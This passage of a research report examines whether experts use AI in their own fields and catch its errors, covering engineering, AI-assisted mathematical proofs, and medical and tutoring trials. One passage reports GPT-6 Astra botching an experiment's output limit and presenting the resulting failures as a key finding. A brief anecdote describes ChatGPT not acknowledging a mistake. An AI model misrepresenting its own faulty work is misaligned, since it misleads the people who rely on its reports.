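The surveys and trials above covered people who work with software, data or research. They don't show how many civil, structural, mechanical or electrical engineers use AI, or what for. But differences in how these engineers work suggest where AI's mistakes would be most serious for them.

A structural engineer cannot test a bridge until it collapses and then restore it, the way a developer can restore an earlier version of a program. Calculations and computer simulations can reveal many errors before construction, but only if the engineer has described the structure, loads and ground correctly. Some errors appear only years later, in a storm or under an unusually heavy load.

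Bending moment measures how strongly a load bends a beam. If the beam rests on a support at each end and carries an even load along its length, the largest bending moment is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the length. A load of 10 kilonewtons per metre on a 6-metre beam gives 45 kilonewton-metres. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet that uses *wL*²/12 instead, the result is 30, a third too low. The spreadsheet runs without any warning, and its formula is correct for a different case, a beam held rigidly at both ends.

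A structural engineer might notice this error in seconds, while running the spreadsheet a hundred times would not reveal it. Because the engineer's knowledge makes this check quick and easy, AI is safer to use in the engineer's own field than outside it. But the check becomes slow and laborious when the spreadsheet covers hundreds of connected parts.

Building codes set minimum requirements for loads and safety margins. They differ between places and change over time, so an AI answer can get the physics right and still rely on the wrong edition of a code. In the United States, states license professional engineers, and the engineer in charge of a structure usually has to seal the drawings. By sealing them, the engineer takes professional responsibility for them, as a lawyer does by signing a brief.

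In July 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell and killed 114 people. The structural engineers had approved someone else's change to the steel rods that held the walkways up without calculating its effect. The change had doubled the load on some of the connections, and two of the engineers later lost their Missouri licences. An engineer who accepts a chatbot's design change without doing the calculation would take the same risk.

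Some engineers outside software can find errors quickly. A mechanical engineer can print a plastic bracket and test it the same afternoon, and an electrical engineer can simulate a small circuit in minutes. A mistake in a finished computer chip, however, may take months to fix because the manufacturer has to produce a new version. Software errors also range from a faulty website button, which is a minor nuisance, to a fault in the program that controls a medical pump, which can injure someone before a developer sees it.

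If the effort of finding errors matters more than how often AI makes them, engineers should be most willing to use AI for first drafts, simple scripts and designs they can test quickly. They should be most reluctant to rely on it for the final calculations behind a sealed drawing, even if they think it is usually right. Researchers could test this by asking the same engineers, for each task, how accurate they expect AI to be and how long it would take them to find a mistake.

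## How do scientists and mathematicians use AI in their own fields?

Most researchers use AI in their work, and surveys found that worry about its errors grew along with its use. The strongest evidence against the popular claim that experts avoid AI because they see its errors comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where leading experts now take the main ideas of some papers from an AI model.

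Researchers adopted LLMs early. According to Hayati and colleagues, *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 816 published researchers and found that 81% used LLMs for tasks such as finding information, editing and developing ideas.

Several later surveys asked about AI in general. The publisher Wiley describes its survey in a press release, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers*. The figures from Elsevier, another publisher, come from sanand0's web page *Researcher of the Future*. PolicyViz (2026) summarises a survey of members of a US association for public policy research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of scientists conducted for a project by Google and MIT.

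| Survey | Respondents | Date | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley | 2,430 researchers | August 2025 | 84% |
| Elsevier | 3,234 researchers in 113 countries | August–September 2025 | 58% for work |
| Policy researchers | 322 | April–May 2026 | 84% in the past year, a third daily |
| Google and MIT | More than 600 scientists | Published September 2026 | Nearly half daily |

Elsevier also reports that the share who had used AI for any purpose was 84%. The share who had used it for work was 58%, up from 37% in early 2024.

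### More use and more worry

In Wiley's surveys, researchers became more worried about AI's errors as more of them used it. The share of researchers using AI rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, according to Briefly's *AI gets more 'meh' the more you use it, researchers find*. Over the same period, the share worried about hallucinations rose from 51% to 64%, according to Broken House Company's *Researchers’ trust in AI declines despite increased adoption* (2026).

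In 2025, 84% of researchers used AI and 64% worried about hallucinations, so at least 48% did both.

Researchers also lowered their opinion of what AI can do. In 2024 they believed it already outperformed people in more than half of the uses Wiley listed, but in 2025 they believed this of less than a third, according to Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*. Wiley plausibly attributes the change to hands-on experience, but as with lawyers and developers, the newer users may also have been more sceptical.

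Researchers had reasons besides errors for not using AI more. In the 2025 survey, 57% named a lack of guidelines and training as a main barrier.

Wiley's figures end in August 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since then. A more recent OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), covered 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. According to a Chinese news article, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), the team also surveyed 251 of them, and about 45% said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value. These scientists had signed up for free access to AI, so they were probably keener on it than their colleagues. Wiley asked a different question, so we can't tell whether worry has risen or fallen since 2025.

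### What researchers keep for themselves

Researchers use AI mostly to read and write. In the OpenAI study, reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication another 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026, in Chinese). Elsevier found that researchers used AI more to find and summarise research (61%) than to analyse data (38%), according to Digital Scholarship's *Researcher of the Future* (2025). Some of this reading will have been outside their own field.

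Developing ideas is closer to the core of a scientist's job, and 68% of the scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT for it at least three times. The scientists supplied the starting point in most of these messages. They asked the model to refine an existing idea in about 36% of them and gave it a specific question to work on in 35%. In 23%, they asked it to propose what to investigate.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This fits the idea that experts scrutinise AI most in the areas they know best, but the scientists were still using it there. The figure is only a rough measure of checking, since a scientist can test an answer without telling the chatbot.

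Hayati and colleagues cite a study in which scientists were willing to use LLMs for writing, coding and literature reviews but resisted automating whole projects. Their own participants, who worked across two disciplines, also selected and combined the AI's findings themselves.

Some critics object even to AI-generated ideas that contain no mistakes. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant quoted by 许, worries that AI will draw researchers towards the same popular topics. She is also concerned about peer review, because more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or ban.

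Published papers make AI use look rarer than it is. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment*, a survey of 4,003 US researchers in late 2025, found "deep divisions" over AI but broad agreement that researchers should disclose its use. But nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the extent of their use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). One reason may be that many don't know the rules. In the same survey, 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use, according to Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026).

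### How AI became routine in theoretical computer science

In September 2025, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described using GPT-5 on a proof about quantum complexity classes, his own specialty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says the model got it wrong, he explained how he knew, and after a few more attempts it gave him something better. He thought AI could help experts get unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". Aaronson used his expertise to correct the kind of error that, according to the popular claim, should have put him off.

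By November 2026, AI was proving famous conjectures, including one that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009, as he reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Later that month, Yupan Liu used AI to help prove that two messages are enough for a certain kind of quantum protocol to reach its full power. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that in 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory, and Liu's use of AI would have seemed strange and wonderful. Now it "didn't even raise an eyebrow", and he had to remind himself that the result existed. Aaronson is describing his own research community, so we can't infer from his remarks what share of mathematicians work this way.

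Experts also judge whether AI's ideas are new. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) discusses the problem of finding the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew the answer was five, six or seven, and OpenAI proved that it is at least six.

The AI had shown that any colouring with five colours would imply a more orderly one, called "weak measurable", and then that no such colouring exists. Gasarch had first assumed that it searched for a larger version of the 1,581-point network behind the previous bound. He could tell, as a reader without his background could not, that measurable colourings were an old idea but that using them to settle the question for all colourings was new.

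### The minimum spanning tree algorithm

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the points in a network with the smallest total weight, such as length.

Suppose a company wants to connect four towns, A, B, C and D, by cable. It can build five links, at a cost of 1 for AB, 2 for BC, 3 for AC, 4 for CD and 5 for BD. The most expensive link in any loop is unnecessary, so the company can leave out AC, which forms a loop with AB and BC, and BD, which forms one with BC and CD. The remaining three links connect all four towns at a cost of 7.

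The open question was how fast a computer can find this tree in a network with *m* links. An algorithm takes linear time if its running time grows at most in proportion to *m*. Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the best deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, was slower than linear time only by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor was therefore a major advance in theory but won't make much difference to a cable company.

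Pettie and Ramachandran (1999), in *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, had already found a deterministic algorithm that is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor. But they couldn't say how fast it was, because its running time is proportional to the number of edge-weight comparisons the best possible method needs in the worst case, and nobody knew that number.

Khanna, Putterman and Song proved that this number grows at most in proportion to *m* (Zadeh, 2026, *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*). Combined with the earlier work, their proof gives a linear-time algorithm. It also means that Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm had always run in linear time, although nobody proved it for 27 years.

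In a statement that Aaronson quotes, the authors say the paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort settings, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it.

AI can be worth using on a problem like this even if most of its attempts fail, because checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem. If a proof would take 100 weeks to find by hand, and prompting and checking take five weeks, then by the formula from software development, AI saves time on average when it succeeds more than 5% of the time. The case for using AI is even stronger for an open problem, since working by hand might never produce a proof.

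Other researchers quickly built on the result. Before the end of November, one researcher had shown that 944*m* comparisons are always enough, and Zadeh had reduced this to 5.824*m*. Zadeh also proved that some networks need more than 1.641*m* comparisons. Zadeh got the upper bound by adapting part of Khanna, Putterman and Song's method, which is some further evidence that other experts can follow and use it.

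We don't know how many wrong proofs the model produced before the right one, and researchers rarely publish failed attempts. The case shows that leading experts are willing to take central ideas from AI, but not how often this works.

### What a proof checker does

Many recent AI proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author, whether human or AI, writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic. If the proof relies on an invented theorem or skips a step, Lean rejects it or flags the gap.

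Lean checks the argument itself, so it is more thorough than the databases lawyers use to check citations. It is also more thorough than software tests, which try only some of the possible inputs.

An expert can therefore know that a proof is correct without trusting whoever wrote it or following every page. The expert still has to trust Lean's kernel and check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions and that the formal theorem means what it is supposed to mean.

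The last check still takes knowledge of the subject. In the problem about colouring the plane, only points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Suppose someone wrote the rule in Lean as "one unit apart or less". Five colours would then not be enough, because even a tiny disc contains infinitely many points, and each would need its own colour. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would have no bearing on the original problem.

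In *Return to Moravia* (2026), a Brown University computer science assignment, students learn to guard against this kind of mistake. They have already written a program that finds minimum spanning trees, and they ask Claude to translate it into Lean and help prove that it works. They must keep the translation close to their original code so that they can recognise it.

Aaronson says that Lean certifies proofs to a level "considerably beyond" what journals normally demand. Human experts make mistakes, and in 2019 he blogged about an attempted proof of his own conjecture, but the proof turned out to be wrong. He now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because both companies have repeatedly backed up their claims with Lean.

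Some critics point to small differences between the Lean version of a proof and the written one, but Aaronson dismisses these as trivial. He is right if the differences are in the written explanation, because the formal proof still holds, but a difference in the statement of the theorem would matter much more.

Aaronson thinks it might take years to understand some of the new results, even once their proofs are known to be correct. Some theorists are mainly concerned about what their own work is now for, a question that more accurate AI would make more urgent. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) asks whether the purpose of theoretical computer science is to create knowledge, share it, teach students or solve practical problems. He wants senior researchers to decide what is worth preserving and to look after their junior colleagues.

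### Experiments, archives and interpretation

A proof checker can confirm that a physicist's conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe nature. On 25 November 2026, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. He developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that within days physicists were divided over whether the theory works. Chandrasekaran also works for OpenAI, so he is not a typical user.

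In experimental fields, AI can generate ideas faster than scientists can test them. For example, a model might generate 50 drug candidates in a minute, while testing each one in cells could take weeks. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output.

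Scientists can spot some errors without an experiment. In Rockefeller University's *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science*, a researcher recalls that ChatGPT got the proportions of substances in a reaction wrong and did not acknowledge the mistake when the researcher argued with it. The researcher still found it useful for improving simple laboratory procedures.

The economist Marina Chugunova, who analysed a survey of more than 6,000 researchers in Germany, says that those who do manual, technical work are the most sceptical about AI. In *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision* (Fisch, 2026), she says this is unsurprising because AI offers them little. She also says that language models struggle to be highly precise. In the humanities, however, she thinks AI is opening up collections of texts that researchers previously could not analyse.

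Checking AI's work on a large collection of documents can be slow. Suppose a historian uses AI to sort 5,000 letters by whether they support a rebellion. Finding ten mistakes in a random sample of 200 would suggest an error rate of about 5%, but it wouldn't show which of the other letters AI got wrong. Some apparent mistakes may be differences of interpretation, because two historians could read the same sarcastic letter differently. To check a quotation, the historian would have to go back to the original document.

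In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) make the broader objection that frontier research depends on unwritten knowledge that experts share mostly in conversation, while LLMs learn from text. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a fringe paper that rejected the standard way of detecting the waves. One admitted that its author "knows how to write a scientific paper", but the physicists still chose not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity.

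Collins and Thorne also argue that LLMs get better at a puzzle because people have written more about it or corrected the models by hand, not because the models reason better. That explanation does not easily account for AI proofs of conjectures that nobody had solved. But Collins and Thorne expect machines to contribute to fields where researchers agree on the rules and mainly solve puzzles, which describes much of mathematics. Their objection is stronger when scientists must decide which odd result deserves a year of laboratory work, because experts may know unpublished details of a rival group's methods.

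## Do experts catch AI errors in their own field?

Experts catch many AI errors in their own field, usually more than novices do. But when researchers mix wrong advice with right, doctors, tutors and teachers still accept some mistakes they know enough to correct. They also reject good advice, so part of their apparent skill at spotting errors is general caution.

### How experts grade AI on their own subject

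For *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) recruited ten experts in subjects ranging from quantum information to ballroom dance. Each expert wrote five common and five niche questions about their own subject, then rated the accuracy of answers from ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for search, on a five-point scale. Of the 200 answers, 111 got one of the top two ratings and 38 got one of the bottom two.

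Seven of the ten experts gave at least one answer the lowest mark. A toxicologist noticed that ChatGPT had listed the causes of the wrong type of acidosis, a condition in which the blood is too acidic. The dance expert noticed that YouChat had described the wrong waltz. The writing showed few signs of these mistakes, since the experts rated the answers' coherence 4.5 out of 5 on average.

Only three of the experts would recommend ChatGPT for professional use, and none would recommend YouChat. But seven would recommend these chatbots for general questions about the same subject. Their recommendations depended on whether the use was professional or casual, rather than on whether the subject was in their own field.

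Even in their own field, experts can't always say whether an answer is an error. These experts' marks were not entirely consistent. When the opera expert asked whether the singer Maria Callas was American, ChatGPT answered no and YouChat answered yes, and the expert gave each answer at most 2 out of 5. A linguist called one answer invalid but admitted that some other linguists would agree with it.

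The errors seem to be most common at the level where experts work. In the same year, 198 faculty members at Delft University of Technology graded ChatGPT's answers to 594 questions on science and engineering (Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues, 2023, *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*). They rated the answers "mostly correct" on average, but ratings fell as the educational level of the questions rose. This fits the idea that specialists see more errors at work partly because they ask harder questions there.

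Those chatbots are long out of date. Staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, have since given six current models 11 tasks from their own jobs and graded the results (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

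Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They consider a task with that score a failure because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which a reader who had never run such an experiment might have believed.

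Newer models did not pass either. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch still uses AI despite finding these errors. Its researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates its chart-making.

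Grading shows that experts can find errors, but not how many they miss. Graders are also looking for faults, while people using AI at work are mainly trying to get something done. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which expert tutors supervised an AI tutor called LearnLM and approved the vast majority of its messages. The messages may have been good, as the tutors said in interviews, but tutors who missed errors would also have approved most of them. To tell whether experts are missing errors, researchers need to know in advance which advice is wrong.

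### Skin diagnosis with right and wrong advice

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments of this kind, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. Each participant looked at 12 photographs of skin and received a diagnosis from an image-recognition program, which was wrong in a few cases.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest gave only the AI's diagnosis and confidence level. The others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can analyse images.

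The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Some made their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The rest saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the researchers hid the AI's.

The lay people judged whether each photograph showed an ordinary mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs. Its advice raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% overall, but the effect depended on whether the advice was right.

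| What lay people saw with the AI's diagnosis | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The LLM explanation helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The AI was usually right, so people with LLM explanations still gained the most overall, at 7.7 points. If the AI had been wrong half the time, they would have lost points.

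These explanations rarely contained invented symptoms. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the LLM's explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but unusual benign moles can have it too. A lay person could see the asymmetry in the photograph without knowing that it proved little.

The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with help from a list of 445 skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall".

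This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. A wrong suggestion can lower a doctor's accuracy only if the doctor would otherwise have been right, and these doctors were right about one time in nine. A doctor who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the accuracy figure. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy, so wrong suggestions could lower their accuracy much more.

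The physicians were also slow to accept good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, but with its help their first choice was right only about a third of the time. The right diagnosis was among their three choices in about 60% of cases. They were cautious about AI in general, which protects against wrong advice but isn't the same as being able to tell right advice from wrong.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups' results are not directly comparable because the tasks differed, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They labelled participants "deferential" if they gave no correct answers on photographs that the AI had got wrong. After they adjusted for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13).

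That comparison is fairer, but the label "deferential" is rough. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each photograph would get two photographs wrong 78% of the time and count as deferential. Some of the gap could therefore reflect the physicians' greater knowledge of skin diseases, not a greater willingness to overrule AI.

Xu and colleagues wrote in their abstract that when the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its advice first, but the detailed results are less clear. The share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI's advice first, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those given LLM explanations. Final accuracy across all the photographs was about the same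 whether or not the AI's advice came first.

The low scores also make it unclear whether skin diagnosis counts as these physicians' own field. Primary care physicians see rashes regularly but are not dermatologists, and the researchers gave them only a photograph, with no medical history and no patient to examine. Dermatologists would start from a much higher score, so testing them could show more clearly whether wrong advice lowers it.

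### Physicians with AI training

A trial in Pakistan avoided the problem of low scores by using cases that most of the physicians could solve. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources.

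The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, then scored each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it.

| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
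|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice, so the effect on the other three was probably about twice as large. If the physicians given flawed advice did as well on their sound cases as the other group did overall, they misdiagnosed about 38% of the cases with a planted error, compared with about 10% for the group given only sound advice.

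These physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT and whether to follow it. About 70% of both groups consulted it, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors.

The trial had 22 physicians in each group, enough to show that flawed advice led to worse diagnoses than sound advice, but too few to show whether experienced physicians or specialists resisted the errors better than others. More of the able physicians could also have ended up in one group by chance. The trial used only six invented cases, which cover little of medicine.

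The trial's lack of a group without AI is a bigger limitation than its size. Physicians given sound advice may have scored well partly because ChatGPT helped them. If physicians would have scored 75% on their own, the flawed advice barely lowered the other group's scores, and the difference came mainly from that group not getting useful help. The researchers attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but this comparison can't show that.

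The study also had no group of physicians without training, so we don't know whether the 20-hour course helped. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes another study, in which participants used ChatGPT on law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

### Tutors and teachers

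In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how often people accepted an AI's errors and how often they rejected its good advice. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from the online panel Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is about something specific the student did, preferably an effort, rather than a general "good job". After a short training module, participants judged 20 examples without AI and 80 with a verdict from GPT-4, which was right in 16 of every 20 cases.

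The table shows how often each group gave the wrong answer on examples the AI got wrong. Participants without AI saw only the example.

| What participants saw | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% |

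These examples were hard even without AI, so only the increase from the first row is due to the AI's advice. When the AI gave only a verdict, the increase was about 14 points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors. The tutors' training protected them somewhat, but they still made many errors by following the AI.

The tutors' caution led them to make more mistakes when the AI was right. Calculating from the reported averages, tutors who saw only the AI's verdict answered wrongly on about 21% of the examples it had judged correctly, compared with 13% for non-tutors. Because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, the tutors were slightly less accurate than non-tutors across all the conditions, at 71.2% against 74.7%. Both groups would have done better, at 80%, if they had always accepted the AI's verdict.

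The tutors were not very expert, however. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they did no better at the task than people from the panel. They may have been more confident in their judgement without it being any better, which would explain why they overruled both good and bad advice more often.

Teachers can also accept an error when they have the correct answer in front of them. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked more than 1,300 teachers in Greece to grade a piece of student work in their own subject. A checklist showed which parts of the work were right. Each teacher also saw a suggested score of five out of ten, which the researchers randomly labelled as coming from an AI system or a colleague.

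The suggested score was always wrong. Some teachers graded work that deserved an eight, and others graded work that deserved a two. When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if they thought AI had suggested it than if they thought a colleague had. When the score was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

The same teachers rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most didn't want to use it for grading. Yet they corrected the AI's harsh score less than the colleague's, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust made experts vigilant. The researchers found that teachers took the harsh score as a sign that the AI was rigorous. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers.

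The checklist made the right score fairly easy to work out, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. The teachers had to be willing to overrule the suggestion as well as able to see that it was wrong. But each teacher graded only one piece of work, and the grade did not affect a real student.

### Forming a view first

An expert who has already reached a diagnosis will notice if the AI's differs, but one who sees the AI's diagnosis first may look for signs that confirm it. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and their results on deference weakly support this.

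However, people hold on to their first view even when it is wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In the Danish experiment, doctors also gave their own estimate first, and about a third then largely ignored a useful AI result.

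Forming a view first therefore helps an expert notice a disagreement with the AI, but doesn't show who is right. It should help most when the expert is more reliable than the AI and can investigate each disagreement. If an expert is right 95% of the time and the AI 80%, the AI will be wrong in most of their disagreements. If the figures are reversed, the expert will be wrong in most of them and will lose accuracy by always sticking to the first answer.

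### Time and fluent wording

None of these trials varied how much time people had, so they cannot show how much more experts would catch without time pressure. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still accepted many of the errors. Some checks take time, such as reading a court decision, and most of the lawyers who filed invented citations had not made that check.

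Extra time doesn't help much if people spend it reading the AI's argument. In the tutoring study, people took about six or seven seconds per example when they saw only the AI's verdict, and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw written reasoning. But the reasoning made them more likely to follow wrong verdicts and did not improve their overall accuracy. It also reduced the tutors' advantage. With reasoning and no highlighting, the difference between tutors and non-tutors on examples the AI got wrong was no longer statistically significant.

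Written explanations are persuasive partly because they are equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States answers from three LLMs and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects.

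The researchers used a measure called AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose someone rates two right answers at 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones at 80% and 50%. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75.

With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, which the explanations did not convey.

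Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. The researchers calculated that matching such phrases to the model's internal probability would help people judge which answers to believe.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had chosen many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident on this set.

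On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of them. Doubting an answer is of limited use to people who don't know a better one. Experts often know a better one, which may be why the physicians and tutors overruled AI more often, though the tutors' results show that confidence in one's own answer is not enough.

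### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

Experts catch an error most easily when it contradicts something they already know. In Peskoff and Stewart's study, ChatGPT wrote that the American Thyroid Association recommends a biopsy for any thyroid nodule larger than one centimetre. The radiologist knew the guidelines and could reject this without looking anything up.

Expertise helps less with spotting invented sources, as the fake court cases showed. A neuroscientist in the same study gave a YouChat answer full marks for accuracy, although it cited a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find.

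Some errors don't show in the finished work. The flawed experiment at Epoch AI produced a plausible finding, and the only way to discover the problem was to look at how the model had set up the runs. An expert who had made the same mistake before would know to check the output limit, but another expert in the same field might accept the finding as reasonable.

This kind of error may become more important as models improve. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that the best models' remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick, 2026). An expert who learned to distrust chatbots in 2023 may still check every reference but overlook a badly designed experiment.

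AI can also influence experts without making any error they could catch. Requarth describes a neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence, because she judges each comment herself. She can probably tell when the science is wrong. But if the AI criticises one part of a proposal, she may spend her time on that part and miss a more serious weakness elsewhere, even if she rejects every change it suggests.

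Experts may not notice this kind of influence. In a study Requarth cites, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement. No one has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts in the same way.

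## Is error what keeps experts from using AI in their own field?

Seeing AI make mistakes makes people less willing to use it, but this is only one of several reasons experts avoid it. In experiments, professionals have discounted advice from tools they had never seen fail. Employees who don't use AI also give habit, privacy and ethics as reasons. Because experts can already do the work well, they may have less to gain from AI in their own field than outside it, even if it is equally accurate in both.

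Some experts do avoid AI because they see its errors in their own field. Fortune (2026) reports that a lawyer named Bloch tried AI for legal research and found that it tended to make things up, even in tools built for lawyers. If the tools she tried were that unreliable, her wariness was good judgement rather than algorithm aversion.

### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

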